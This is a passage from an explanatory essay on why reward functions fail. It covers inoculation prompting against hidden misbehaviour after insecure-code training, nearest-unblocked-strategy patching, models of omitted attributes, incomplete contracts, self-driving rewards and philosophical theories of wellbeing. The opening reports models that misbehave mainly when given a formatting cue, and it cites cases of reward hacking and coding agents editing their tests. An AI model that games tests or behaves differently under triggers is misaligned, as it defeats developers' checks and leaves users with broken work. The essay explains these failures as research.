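Adding good examples to the training data had a similar weakness. When 90 percent of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave bad answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 25 percent of the time when told to format its answers like code. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rate for code-formatted answers was still 22.3 percent. A developer who used only the standard questions would have concluded that both models were fine.

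These experiments mostly trained models by imitation, whereas Anthropic uses inoculation in reinforcement learning. There, a model learns from its own attempts and usually writes out its reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate these conditions. Training on the model's own answers and including written reasoning each tended to reduce the hidden misbehaviour, but neither removed it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Wong and co-authors in which inoculation during reinforcement learning gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

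Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation can be worth using, because it often removes the bad behaviour in ordinary use and makes it rarer even when a cue is present. But inoculation doesn't fix the reward. The model in Anthropic's experiment kept cheating in nearly every task, so a developer who wants working code still has to find and close the loopholes in the tests.

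## Why not write down everything that matters?

Most of the failures so far seem to have an obvious fix. If a boat scores points by circling in a lagoon, the designer can add a bonus for finishing the race. If a coding agent edits its tests, the designer can penalize that. A designer who kept adding such terms would end up with a long reward function that lists everything people care about in the task and gives each item a weight.

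Longer lists often help. A car whose reward covers comfort as well as speed will probably brake more gently than one rewarded only for speed. But the designer also has to know when the list is complete and how bad it would be to miss something.

### Machines and wishes

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control in animals and machines, saw this problem when computers could barely play chess. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) noted that draughts programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He thought armies might one day use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because real nuclear wars would be too destructive to use for training. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might follow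 a strategy that won under those rules but destroyed the country.

Wiener compared this to stories in which magic grants a wish too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener advised people to make sure that the purpose they give a machine is what they actually want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

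He gave this advice for machines that people can't effectively interfere with once they have started, because they act too fast or their actions are irreversible. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. The owner could have stopped the factory if he had found out six months earlier. So the danger comes from a wrong purpose combined with slow supervision, and faster supervision would reduce it even if the purpose stayed wrong.

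*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) tells a story about adding clauses to a wish. You are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your mother is inside. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a suitable outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you enter a formula that makes a reset less likely the further your mother is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

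If you forbid explosions, your mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You could forbid falls too, but you also care whether she is burned, whether the rescue terrifies her, and whether the family dog dies. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a 2024 note, he adds that his point was about how much an AI system would have to value, not how much it could understand.

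That conclusion seems too strong, because the result also depends on how strongly the device favours some futures over others. Suppose that without the device, firefighters would rescue your mother one time in 10, and an explosion would throw her out one time in 100,000. If the device only resets futures in which she is still inside, a rescue remains 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. The formula in the story is much more dangerous because it favours every extra metre. If the device is 10,000 times as likely to keep a future in which she lands far away as one in which she is rescued, the explosion becomes as likely as the rescue. A short wish can be fairly safe when the device only picks from ordinary futures, but not when it searches for the most extreme one.

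### The nearest route still allowed

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what happens when designers add prohibitions one at a time. A system finds the highest-scoring option, and the designer forbids it. The system then picks the best remaining option, which is often nearly the same, because whatever made the first option score well makes similar options score well too.

Arbital's example is a system that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it discovers heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for giving people heroin, and later one for giving them any drug. With some invented scores, this is how the options compare:

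| Option | Original score | After a penalty for heroin | After a penalty for giving any drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Give people cocaine | 88 | 88 | −12 |
| Pay someone else to give them heroin | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Tell jokes and take out the rubbish | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The option the programmers had in mind has the lowest original score, so they would have to find and forbid every option that scores higher. Eventually they seem to succeed, and the system goes back to taking out the rubbish. Then it becomes more capable again and finds a way to alter people's brains directly. Good behaviour after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair will last, because the system may not have found the next option yet.

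A system is likely to replace a forbidden option with another that is just as bad if it searches for whatever scores best, it has too many options for anyone to check, and its designer can't define a good result exactly. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a designer who forbids the centre can be sure that no other square is equivalent. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep forbidding bad ways to win.

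Lawmakers have had this trouble with real drugs. After a government banned a synthetic drug, chemists often started selling a close variant. In 2016 Britain instead banned the supply of nearly all psychoactive substances and listed exceptions, such as alcohol and caffeine. Arbital recommends a similar approach for AI, listing approved methods instead of forbidden ones. A gap in a list of approved methods is much safer, because the system does too little instead of too much. But the list also rules out every good method that nobody has thought of, which is a serious drawback if people wanted the system for its new ideas.

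Paul, a commenter on the Arbital page, agrees that maximising something with a list of exceptions looks hopeless, so he doubts that sensible developers will build advanced systems this way. He may be right about the overall design, but developers still use patches, such as OpenAI's instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins.

A system might also learn the general rule behind the patches. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. After a few such patches, it should be able to infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. The post asks whether a robot could get from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" to a rule against imprisoning small children.

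A commenter on the post is hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another commenter replies that this fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, for example, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits all the evidence.

### What a missing item costs

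An incomplete list might still be good enough. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to study when it isn't. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources keep them from having unlimited amounts of everything. The designer's reward includes only some of these attributes, and the system maximizes that reward.

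Imagine a town with £9 million to spend on clinics, schools and parks. If c, s and p are the amounts in millions, the residents' utility, a number for how well off they are, is

U = √c + √s + √p, where c + s + p can't exceed 9.

The square roots mean that the first million spent on something does more good than the ninth. A system now sets the budget to maximise the part of U that its reward covers:

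| What the reward names | Clinics | Schools | Parks | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| Clinics and schools | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Clinics only | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

When the reward omits the parks, they get nothing, because the system could raise its reward by moving any money they had left to the clinics or schools. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum.

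In this example, a longer list is clearly better. If the town has n equally important items and the reward includes k of them, the residents get √(k/n) of the best possible utility. A reward that includes 90 of 100 items achieves about 95 percent, which few people would object to.

The result changes completely if we replace the square roots with logarithms:

U = ln c + ln s + ln p.

As spending on parks approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does total utility. Even if the town had to spend £1 on parks, utility would be about −10.8, compared with 3.3 for an even split. Under this formula, a reward that named 99 items out of 100 would have the same problem, because spending on the missing item could still approach zero.

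Square roots suit things people can do without, such as parks. Logarithms are more accurate for necessities such as clean water, because no number of schools would make up for having none of it. So the importance of the missing items matters more than their number. Designers will probably remember the most obvious necessities, but they may not think of one that has never been scarce, such as breathable air.

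Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, however bad an outcome you name, full optimisation ends at least as badly if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The square-root town's loss is limited because spending can't go below zero, and spending nothing on parks is only moderately bad. The philosopher Sven Neth doubts that things can get worse without limit. But even a limited loss can be enormous, as in the town that leaves £1 for something essential.

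The harm may also come late. Suppose the town starts with £6 million in savings and spends £1 million on each item, which gives a utility of 3 by the square-root formula. The reward counts only clinics and schools. The system spends the savings first, and utility rises to 5 when clinics and schools have £4 million each. It then takes the parks' £1 million, and utility falls to 4.24. The reward rises throughout, and a council that judged the system by its first few years would have been very satisfied.

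### Do the things people value compete?

The model depends heavily on the assumption that attributes compete for resources. Once the savings are gone, the town can't improve its clinics without taking money from something else. Where attributes don't compete, leaving one out does no harm. A thermostat's goal leaves out nearly everything people value, but it can only turn the heating on and off, so it can't sacrifice friendship or justice for a steadier temperature.

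Some attributes help each other. A farmer who cares only about apples will still look after bees, because apple trees need them. A system that maximises health might keep the parks open if people exercise there. This partly protects an omitted attribute, but only as long as it is the most efficient way to get the rewarded one. The farmer has no reason to keep more bees than the trees need, and he would give up the bees if a machine could pollinate for less money.

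Competition for resources between what a reward includes and what it omits should become more common as systems become more capable. A program that recommends videos can already trade one use of people's attention for another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model such a program with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. If the reward includes only two of these, whichever two they are, full optimisation eventually leaves utility lower than at the start. A system that could also spend money, hire people and lobby governments would have many more ways to take resources from whatever its reward left out.

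The model also assumes that the system never stops optimising, which makes it too pessimistic about systems that developers train for a while and then leave unchanged. It is too optimistic in assuming that the reward measures the listed items perfectly and gives them the right weights, as the town's reward did for clinics and schools. Real designers make mistakes about the items on their list as well as leaving some out.

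### Contracts have gaps too

People have the same difficulty when they hire each other. In theory, a contract could specify what each side owes the other in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* why real contracts almost never do. Their example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Even this seemingly clear agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

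Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody foresaw the situation, and others because writing another clause would cost more than it was worth. The two sides may also leave out a clause because a court couldn't check whether they had kept to it, or leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in reward design for each reason. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", even when designers are competent.

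#### Paying for the part you can measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding an additional item can make things worse. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise their argument, many jobs combine tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that aren't. A school can measure its pupils' test scores, but it can't easily measure how creatively they solve problems. If it pays teachers for higher scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creativity. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though test scores matter.

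Similarly, a garage that pays its mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. The garage can count repairs, but it can't easily check whether a mechanic's diagnosis was honest.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use self-driving cars as an example. A designer can fairly easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but will struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers. Weakening the reward for speed might therefore improve the car's driving overall.

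This lesson only partly carries over to AI. A fixed salary works for teachers because most of them want their pupils to learn, whatever the school pays them for. A network that starts from random numbers has no such motive. If its reward leaves out both test scores and creativity, training won't produce either. Language models may be somewhere in between, because they learn a lot about good work from human text before developers reward them for anything.

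#### The vase in the way

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a robot that is rewarded for each box it moves across a room. The room was empty during training, but a vase is now in the way. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot loses no reward by breaking this one, and going around it takes time.

A person with an equally short contract would walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, her employer could charge her or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel bad. Laws and customs also add terms that her contract leaves out, and courts can settle disputes about those terms. This is why a contract with many gaps can still work well. A reward function has no such support, so when a penalty is missing, nothing else discourages the behaviour in a system that learns only from its reward.

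Adding the customs to the designer's list is difficult because whether someone should break a vase depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for dying patients, the vase hardly matters, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that no one can write down all of a community's norms, just as no one can write a contract that covers every situation. They would prefer a system that can predict how the community would judge an action and count any disapproval against it. Some developers now try something like this by giving a language model written principles to apply.

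Another suggestion is to reward a system for how well the whole business does, as well as for its own task. For example, Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas. A reward based only on correct labels might treat this as one error among thousands, but one that also counted bad publicity would penalize it heavily. This would catch some harms that nobody had listed. However, publicity and revenue are also proxies, and they leave out harms to people whom the company can ignore without bad publicity or lost revenue.

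### A list for a self-driving car

Driving is a good test of listing everything that matters, because people know a lot about what makes a good driver. Knox and colleagues name eight kinds of attribute that a complete reward would need to include: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. Common safety measures, such as miles per collision, cover only two attributes, distance and the number of bad events.

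Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars. As described above, every reward they could test tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause. They worked this out from the crash risk at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If p is the chance of a successful trip at that point, then

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

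The 0.5 comes from assuming that the car crashes halfway through a trip. In the earlier example, with 10 points for arriving and −50 for crashing, p is 5/6, so p/(1 − p) is 5. If a trip is 10 km long, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked even for a car that crashes about every 56 km. No designer would write that figure down as a safety target, but it follows from the weights.

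Such results arise partly because designers usually choose the weights by trial and error. Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used this method. They chose some attributes, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the reward until the driving looked satisfactory. This removes the failures that designers happen to see, but the final weights may suit only the training method, training length and roads that the team tried.

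#### Three items that seem easy

Knox and colleagues then tried to define three of the attributes themselves. For progress, they considered the share of the route that the car completes. A car that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does a car that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would much prefer the second car, because it never leaves them stranded. How bad it is to stop early also depends on why the passenger is travelling. Someone who urgently needs medicine loses much more than someone who wants a snack.

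Obeying the law seems more definite, but the penalties for breaking it include fines, time in court and possibly prison, and there is no obvious way to add these together. The designer would also need the traffic laws of every region in a form a computer can use. Passengers' experience is even harder to specify, since a driver who brakes late may frighten her passengers even if she is in full control. The company could ask passengers to rate each trip, but ratings can be biased, and people may not want to rate every trip.

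A longer list also creates new errors, because items can overlap. If one penalty covers collisions and another covers repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice. The designer can't just delete one, since the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

Knox and colleagues' most promising idea is to express everything in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger, a car that follows this figure should refuse to drive when the chance of killing someone is above 20/11,600,000, or about 1 in 580,000. This threshold leaves out injuries and much else, but it is far stricter than the published rewards, and people can debate it openly. Money gives the items a common unit, but it doesn't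 help with items that nobody has listed.

### Where a short list is enough

For some tasks, though, a designer can write a good reward in one line. A chess program can get 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss. This reward leaves out everything else people care about, but the omission does no harm because the program can only move pieces on a board. The rules define a win exactly, and the program doesn't have to weigh winning against anything outside the game.

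A coding agent's tests give an exact result, but the agent can edit files, including the tests. If a chess program could edit the file that stores the board, rewarding it for winning would no longer be safe. Whether a short reward is good enough therefore depends on what the system can do as well as on the reward itself. It may often be easier to restrict the system's actions than to improve its reward.

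For many useful tasks, as for chess, people can write down nearly everything that matters. A program can check a formal proof step by step, although someone still has to state the right theorem. A system that can only submit proofs also has few ways to cause trouble. When a system cools a data centre, the main concerns are energy use and temperature, and engineers can set temperature limits that the system can't change. Rewards with known gaps can work too, as they did for most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues first trained on number puzzles.

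We can learn less from these successes about open-ended jobs, such as running a company or advising someone on their life. In those jobs, people want the system to have many options, and nobody can say exactly what a good result would be.

### Changing the list along the way

A designer can revise the list of what matters over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also shows how much people can gain by limiting what the system changes and updating its reward.

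Return to the town with £1 million for each item and £6 million in savings. The council again names only two items at a time, but it now forbids the system to change spending on the third. After each round, it names a new pair:

| Reward names | Clinics | Schools | Parks | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Clinics and schools | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Clinics and parks | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.16 |
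| Clinics and schools | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 5.19 |

After three rounds, the town is very close to the best possible result of 5.20, although no single reward included everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in general if each new reward combines two items, the one where a little more would help most and the one where it would help least. Their proof assumes that people value each additional amount of an item no more than the last.

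Updating the reward is much less reliable if the system can change the other items. In the worst case, it might destroy all the parks for a tiny improvement in the schools before anyone could react. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming the system doesn't waste anything, so whatever the parks lose goes to clinics or schools. Small changes then make people better off if the reward includes the items that currently matter most. But the council has to update the reward or stop the system before the changes become large.

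To keep the unnamed items constant, someone has to know what they are, or find a way to limit the system's effects in general without making it useless. People also have to notice when an unnamed item has become more important than a named one. A council can easily see that a park has closed, but it may take years to notice the loss of something like trust between neighbours. The system also mustn't stop people from changing its reward, and it mustn't change the world faster than they can react, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

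## Can human wellbeing be defined precisely enough to serve as the reward?

The town council in the earlier example wanted clinics, schools and parks because they improve people's lives. So instead of listing services, it could reward the system for how well the residents' lives go. This reward wouldn't need an entry for parks, because the score would fall if closing them made people worse off. The council also wouldn't have to revise the reward when something like clean air became scarce for the first time.

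No real town has a formula for its residents' utility like the one in the example. Before anyone can reward a system for wellbeing, someone has to say what wellbeing consists of.

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts it with wealth, which is valuable only for what it leads to. The usual classification of theories comes from Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). *Hedonism* holds that the best life for someone is the happiest one. *Desire theories* hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. *Objective list theories* hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more detailed classification, but these three are enough to show the problem for a reward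 designer, since each leads to a different reward function.

### Pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, one of the best-known hedonists, thought the value of an experience depends mainly on how intense it is and how long it lasts. This suggests the reward

wellbeing = sum of (intensity × duration) over all of a person's experiences,

where pains count as negative. It is hard to see how something could benefit you if you never enjoyed it or anything it led to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats this as part of hedonism's appeal. Hedonism also gives the designer a single unit, so she doesn't have to weigh friendship against knowledge.

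Pleasure is hard to define. Parfit points out that quenching a strong thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that your child is happy have no feeling in common. He suggests that their common feature is that you want these experiences while you are having them. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. According to what Parfit calls *preference-hedonism*, Freud was better off in pain, so a reward for euphoria would have ranked his options in the wrong order.

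The standard objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), which describes a machine that can give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we wouldn't plug in for life, because we want to do things and to be a certain sort of person, as well as to have the experiences. In 1989 he added a case without a machine. An artist is proud of his work and his family, but he never finds out that his critics and friends only pretend to admire him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would want this life for their child, however good it feels to live.

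Hedonists can accept that people recoil from Nozick's experience machine but question whether this shows that anything besides pleasure matters. People who care about novels and friends for their own sake tend to get more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly. Believing that other things matter would therefore be useful even if only pleasure did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the hedonists' best defence and criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism in a few lines. Nozick asks readers who would plug in to check whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because their theory required it.

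Unlike philosophers, a designer who uses pleasure as the reward can't leave the dispute over hedonism unresolved. A sufficiently capable system would aim to connect people to Nozick's experience machine, or to stimulate their brains in some easier way. If hedonism is true, this might be the best thing that ever happened to people, but in Nozick's view, plugging in is a kind of suicide.

### Getting what you want

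If you spend your life in the machine, you never write a novel, though you believe that you did. Your desire to write one therefore goes unfulfilled, and a desire theorist can say that this is bad for you. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls desire satisfaction perhaps the most popular theory of wellbeing. Economists also had a practical reason to adopt it. They can't see pleasure, but they can see what people choose and how much they pay for it. The simplest reward of this kind is

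wellbeing = total strength of fulfilled desires − total strength of unfulfilled desires.

Some desires clearly shouldn't count toward a person's wellbeing. Parfit imagines that he meets a sick stranger and strongly wants him to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life better. He therefore considers a version of the desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life, such as the desire to be a good parent. If a man's mistakes ruin his children's lives, this version implies that his own life went worse, even if he never learns of it or it happens after his death.

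#### The helpful drug dealer

Parfit's main objection to adding up desires uses a case of addiction. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. Every morning from then on, you will have an extremely strong desire for another dose. You will always have enough of the drug to fulfil this desire at once, and nothing else in your life will change.

Suppose your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 100, and each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10. If you refuse the drug, your total is 100. If you accept, your total after n mornings is 10n − 100, which exceeds 100 from the 21st morning on. By this formula, the dealer has then made you better off. A system that maximised the same total could score highly by giving people strong cravings that were easy to satisfy.

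If the desire theory ignored desires that people would prefer not to have, it would imply that agony isn't bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony strongly wants it to stop, but would prefer not to have that desire, since without it there would be no agony. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a large part of it. On this view, the drug makes your life worse because you would prefer a life without the addiction. Many social scientists equate wellbeing with life satisfaction, and *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper, argues that this is a form of the global desire theory.

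Global desires can rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He wants to stay because he has no idea what life would be like as a cook or a gardener, though he could leave to become either. His life might still go better outside. Some philosophers therefore count what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The usual counterexample, from John Rawls, is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants, more than anything, to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. Parfit adds a person who, fully informed, would most like to cause others as much pain as possible without being caught. Anyone who denies that such a life would be best for him has to appeal to something besides his desires.

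#### Wanting less

Desires also adjust to what people can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to describe people who unconsciously give up a desire because wanting what they can't have is painful. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about people who have lived with poverty or oppression so long that they no longer want much. If wellbeing is the fulfilment of desires, these people seem to be doing fairly well.

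This lets a system close the gap between what people want and what they have by changing either one. Suppose a woman wants to become a doctor, and her desire has a strength of 10. While the desire is unmet, it contributes −10 to her score. Paying for years of training would eventually raise this to +10. Persuading her that she never really wanted to be a doctor would raise it to 0, which is half the improvement at a tiny fraction of the cost.

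Desire theorists can reply that some adaptation is healthy. An injured dancer who comes to love teaching has adapted to her circumstances, but it would be strange to dismiss her new desire as unreal. Perhaps desire theorists should exclude only the adapted desires that people would reject on reflection. That seems sensible, but *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* describes the worry that stricter tests for which desires count will encourage policies that override what people actually want.

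### Things that are good anyway

Objective list theories avoid these cases, because on such a theory something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty. The artist with the false friends has a bad life because they deceive him, whether or not he would mind. The corresponding reward is

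wellbeing = w₁ × friendship + w₂ × knowledge + w₃ × achievement + …

But a designer who turned to wellbeing to avoid writing a list has to write one anyway. She has to decide what belongs on it and how much weight each item gets, and anything she omits could end up with nothing, as the parks did. Some philosophers include whatever develops human nature, and others include whatever meets a basic need. Neither principle settles how much friendship someone should give up for an education. T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that personal relations and success in one's aims are both part of a good life, doubts that any theory will give us a way to compare them, because the answer depends so much on context.

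Critics also call these theories elitist. A system with a fixed list might fill a man's evenings with opera although he hates it. Parfit's closing suggestion, which would avoid this, is that people may benefit most from having worthwhile things and wanting them, while knowledge without any enjoyment, or enjoyment of just anything, may have little value. A reward could reflect this by multiplying the scores for having something worthwhile and for wanting it, instead of adding them. If a man scores 8 for knowledge and 0 for wanting it, adding gives 8 and multiplying gives 0. If he scores 4 for each, adding still gives 8, but multiplying gives 16.

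This combined view fits most people's reactions to the cases better than any of the three simple theories. But a designer who adopts it needs a list of things that are good for people, a measure of what people want, and a rule for combining the two. Parfit mentions the combined view as a possibility but doesn't choose between the theories.

### A grieving man

Suppose a man whose wife died two months ago talks to a chatbot every night. The chatbot could give him comforting company for as long as he likes. It could help him return to his friends, which he finds exhausting. Or it could answer his question about whether his wife might have lived if he had called a doctor sooner, and tell him truthfully that she might have.

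To rank these options, we need some assumptions. Company gives him 2 units of pleasure a month. Seeing friends lowers his pleasure by 1 unit a month for three months, then raises it by 4 units a month. The conversation lowers it by 3 units in the first month, then brings him some peace, which adds 1 unit a month. Every night he wants company more than anything else. But when he considers his life as a whole, he most wants to know the truth about his wife's death, and he doesn't want to spend years talking to a machine. The objective list contains friendship and knowledge, with friendship first.

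| Option | Pleasure over six months | All desires added up | Desires about his whole life | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant company | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| Help in returning to friends | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Honest conversation | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Each option ranks first under at least one theory, and changing the weights on the list would rank the conversation above the friends. A good friend would probably do a little of all three, starting with companionship. The chatbot could do the same, but developers who trained it to maximise wellbeing would need a score for every mixture, and the theories would give different scores for those too.

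### What a definition for one person leaves open

Even a designer who has settled on one theory has several choices left.

#### When to measure

The values in the pleasure column depend on the period counted. Over six months, keeping the man company is worth 12 units, helping him return to his friends 9 and the conversation 2. Over a year, the friends are worth 33, company 24 and the conversation 8. On pleasure alone, the chatbot should therefore keep him company if the designer counts six months and help him return to his friends if she counts a year.

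The order of events in a life may matter as well as the total happiness. Nozick thinks most of us would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets sadder, even if both contain the same amount of happiness. Suppose one life is worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 in its four quarters and another is worth 8, 6, 4 and 2, so that each totals 20. If training discounts later rewards, so that each quarter counts for 10 percent less than the one before, the improving life scores about 16.3 and the declining one 18.1. Training would then favour the declining life, which Nozick thinks most people would reject.

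*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward that adds up the value of separate moments can't easily express the importance of keeping a promise or living a life that makes sense as a story, unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history.

Adding up moments also favours longer lives. Parfit compares 50 wonderful years with an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living. If a wonderful year is worth 100 and a drab one is worth 1, the drab life has the higher total once it lasts more than 5,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe the drab life would be better.

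#### Which version of the person

People's preferences change, sometimes because of the choice being evaluated. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening with *King Lear*, where he would be glad of whichever he chose. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. That comparison works for one evening, but a system that can influence people over many years could change them to be as easy to please as possible.

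When someone changes her mind because she has learned something, a system can reasonably try to anticipate what she will want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider other changes much harder to handle, such as a slow drift in her values or a response to an addictive environment. In these cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. Serving only her current preferences gives a system a reason to alter them, and averaging over her past, present and future selves requires weights that nobody knows how to choose.

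#### Adding people together

Suppose a town can build either a park, which Ana wants, or a pool, which Ben wants. Ana's scores are 1 for the park and 0 for the pool, and Ben's are 0 and 2. The pool has the higher total, 2 to 1. But if these scores only describe what Ana and Ben would choose, they have no natural unit. Ana's scores multiplied by 3 would describe her choices exactly as well, including her choices between gambles, but the park would then have the higher total, 3 to 2.

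The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner should, under certain conditions, maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

For Harsanyi's theorem to hold, the planner and all the individuals have to satisfy the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the planner has to prefer whatever everyone prefers. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because a fair judge would imagine having the same chance of being each person. But equal weights mean little unless one person's units of utility can be compared with another's.

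Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that one person's severe illness matters more than another's inconvenience of wearing a mask. But they argue that any comparison between people's wellbeing, even an easy one like this, needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

#### Who decides

Someone has to choose the theory, the period and the weights, and people with different religions and politics will want different choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends objective lists by pointing out that a theory of wellbeing doesn't by itself give anyone permission to interfere, so a philosopher can consistently believe that opera is good for everyone and that nobody should have to attend. A reward function doesn't separate what is good for people from whether to interfere. If attending operas raises the score, training favours whatever gets people to attend, unless the designer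 also rewards leaving people free to choose. Philosophers sometimes include autonomy on the list, but then it needs a weight too.

### Using people's own rewards

Neuroscientists often describe human learning in terms of reward, so perhaps a designer could avoid defining wellbeing and give a system the reward function that people already have. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin proposes testing this idea and others like it by asking whether a life that scored highly on the chosen measure would be good for the person living it. He checks measures against the usual items on objective lists, and he is wary of any measure that would give a high score to life in the experience machine.

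Butlin uses "reward function" to mean a person's inborn tendency to treat some things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as good, and injury and illness as bad. People learn to value other things, such as books, sports and particular friends. A life with a lot of reward would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It would also include knowledge and achievement if, as some researchers think, making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

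Butlin also gives three reasons for doubt. First, in standard reinforcement learning, the reward reaches the learner from outside, whereas people's brains produce their own reward signals. The learner may therefore be only a part of the mind, and someone could give it a high reward by stimulating the brain directly. Second, nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, a life in the experience machine scores very well. Third, the brain seems to have several learning systems, which may use different reward functions, and people may not have reward functions at all.

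The first doubt seems the most serious, because it would remain even if neuroscientists resolved the others. A measure that gives a high score to a person with electrodes in his brain fails Butlin's own test.

### Preferences as evidence

RLHF trains language models on people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, partly because people construct them from reasons and values. Two people may prefer the same film, one because it is funny and the other because it is short. A system can't predict from their choice alone which of them would enjoy a three-hour comedy.

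People also sometimes can't rank two options, even though they don't find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. If she found them equally good, adding £100 to one option should make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. A reward gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

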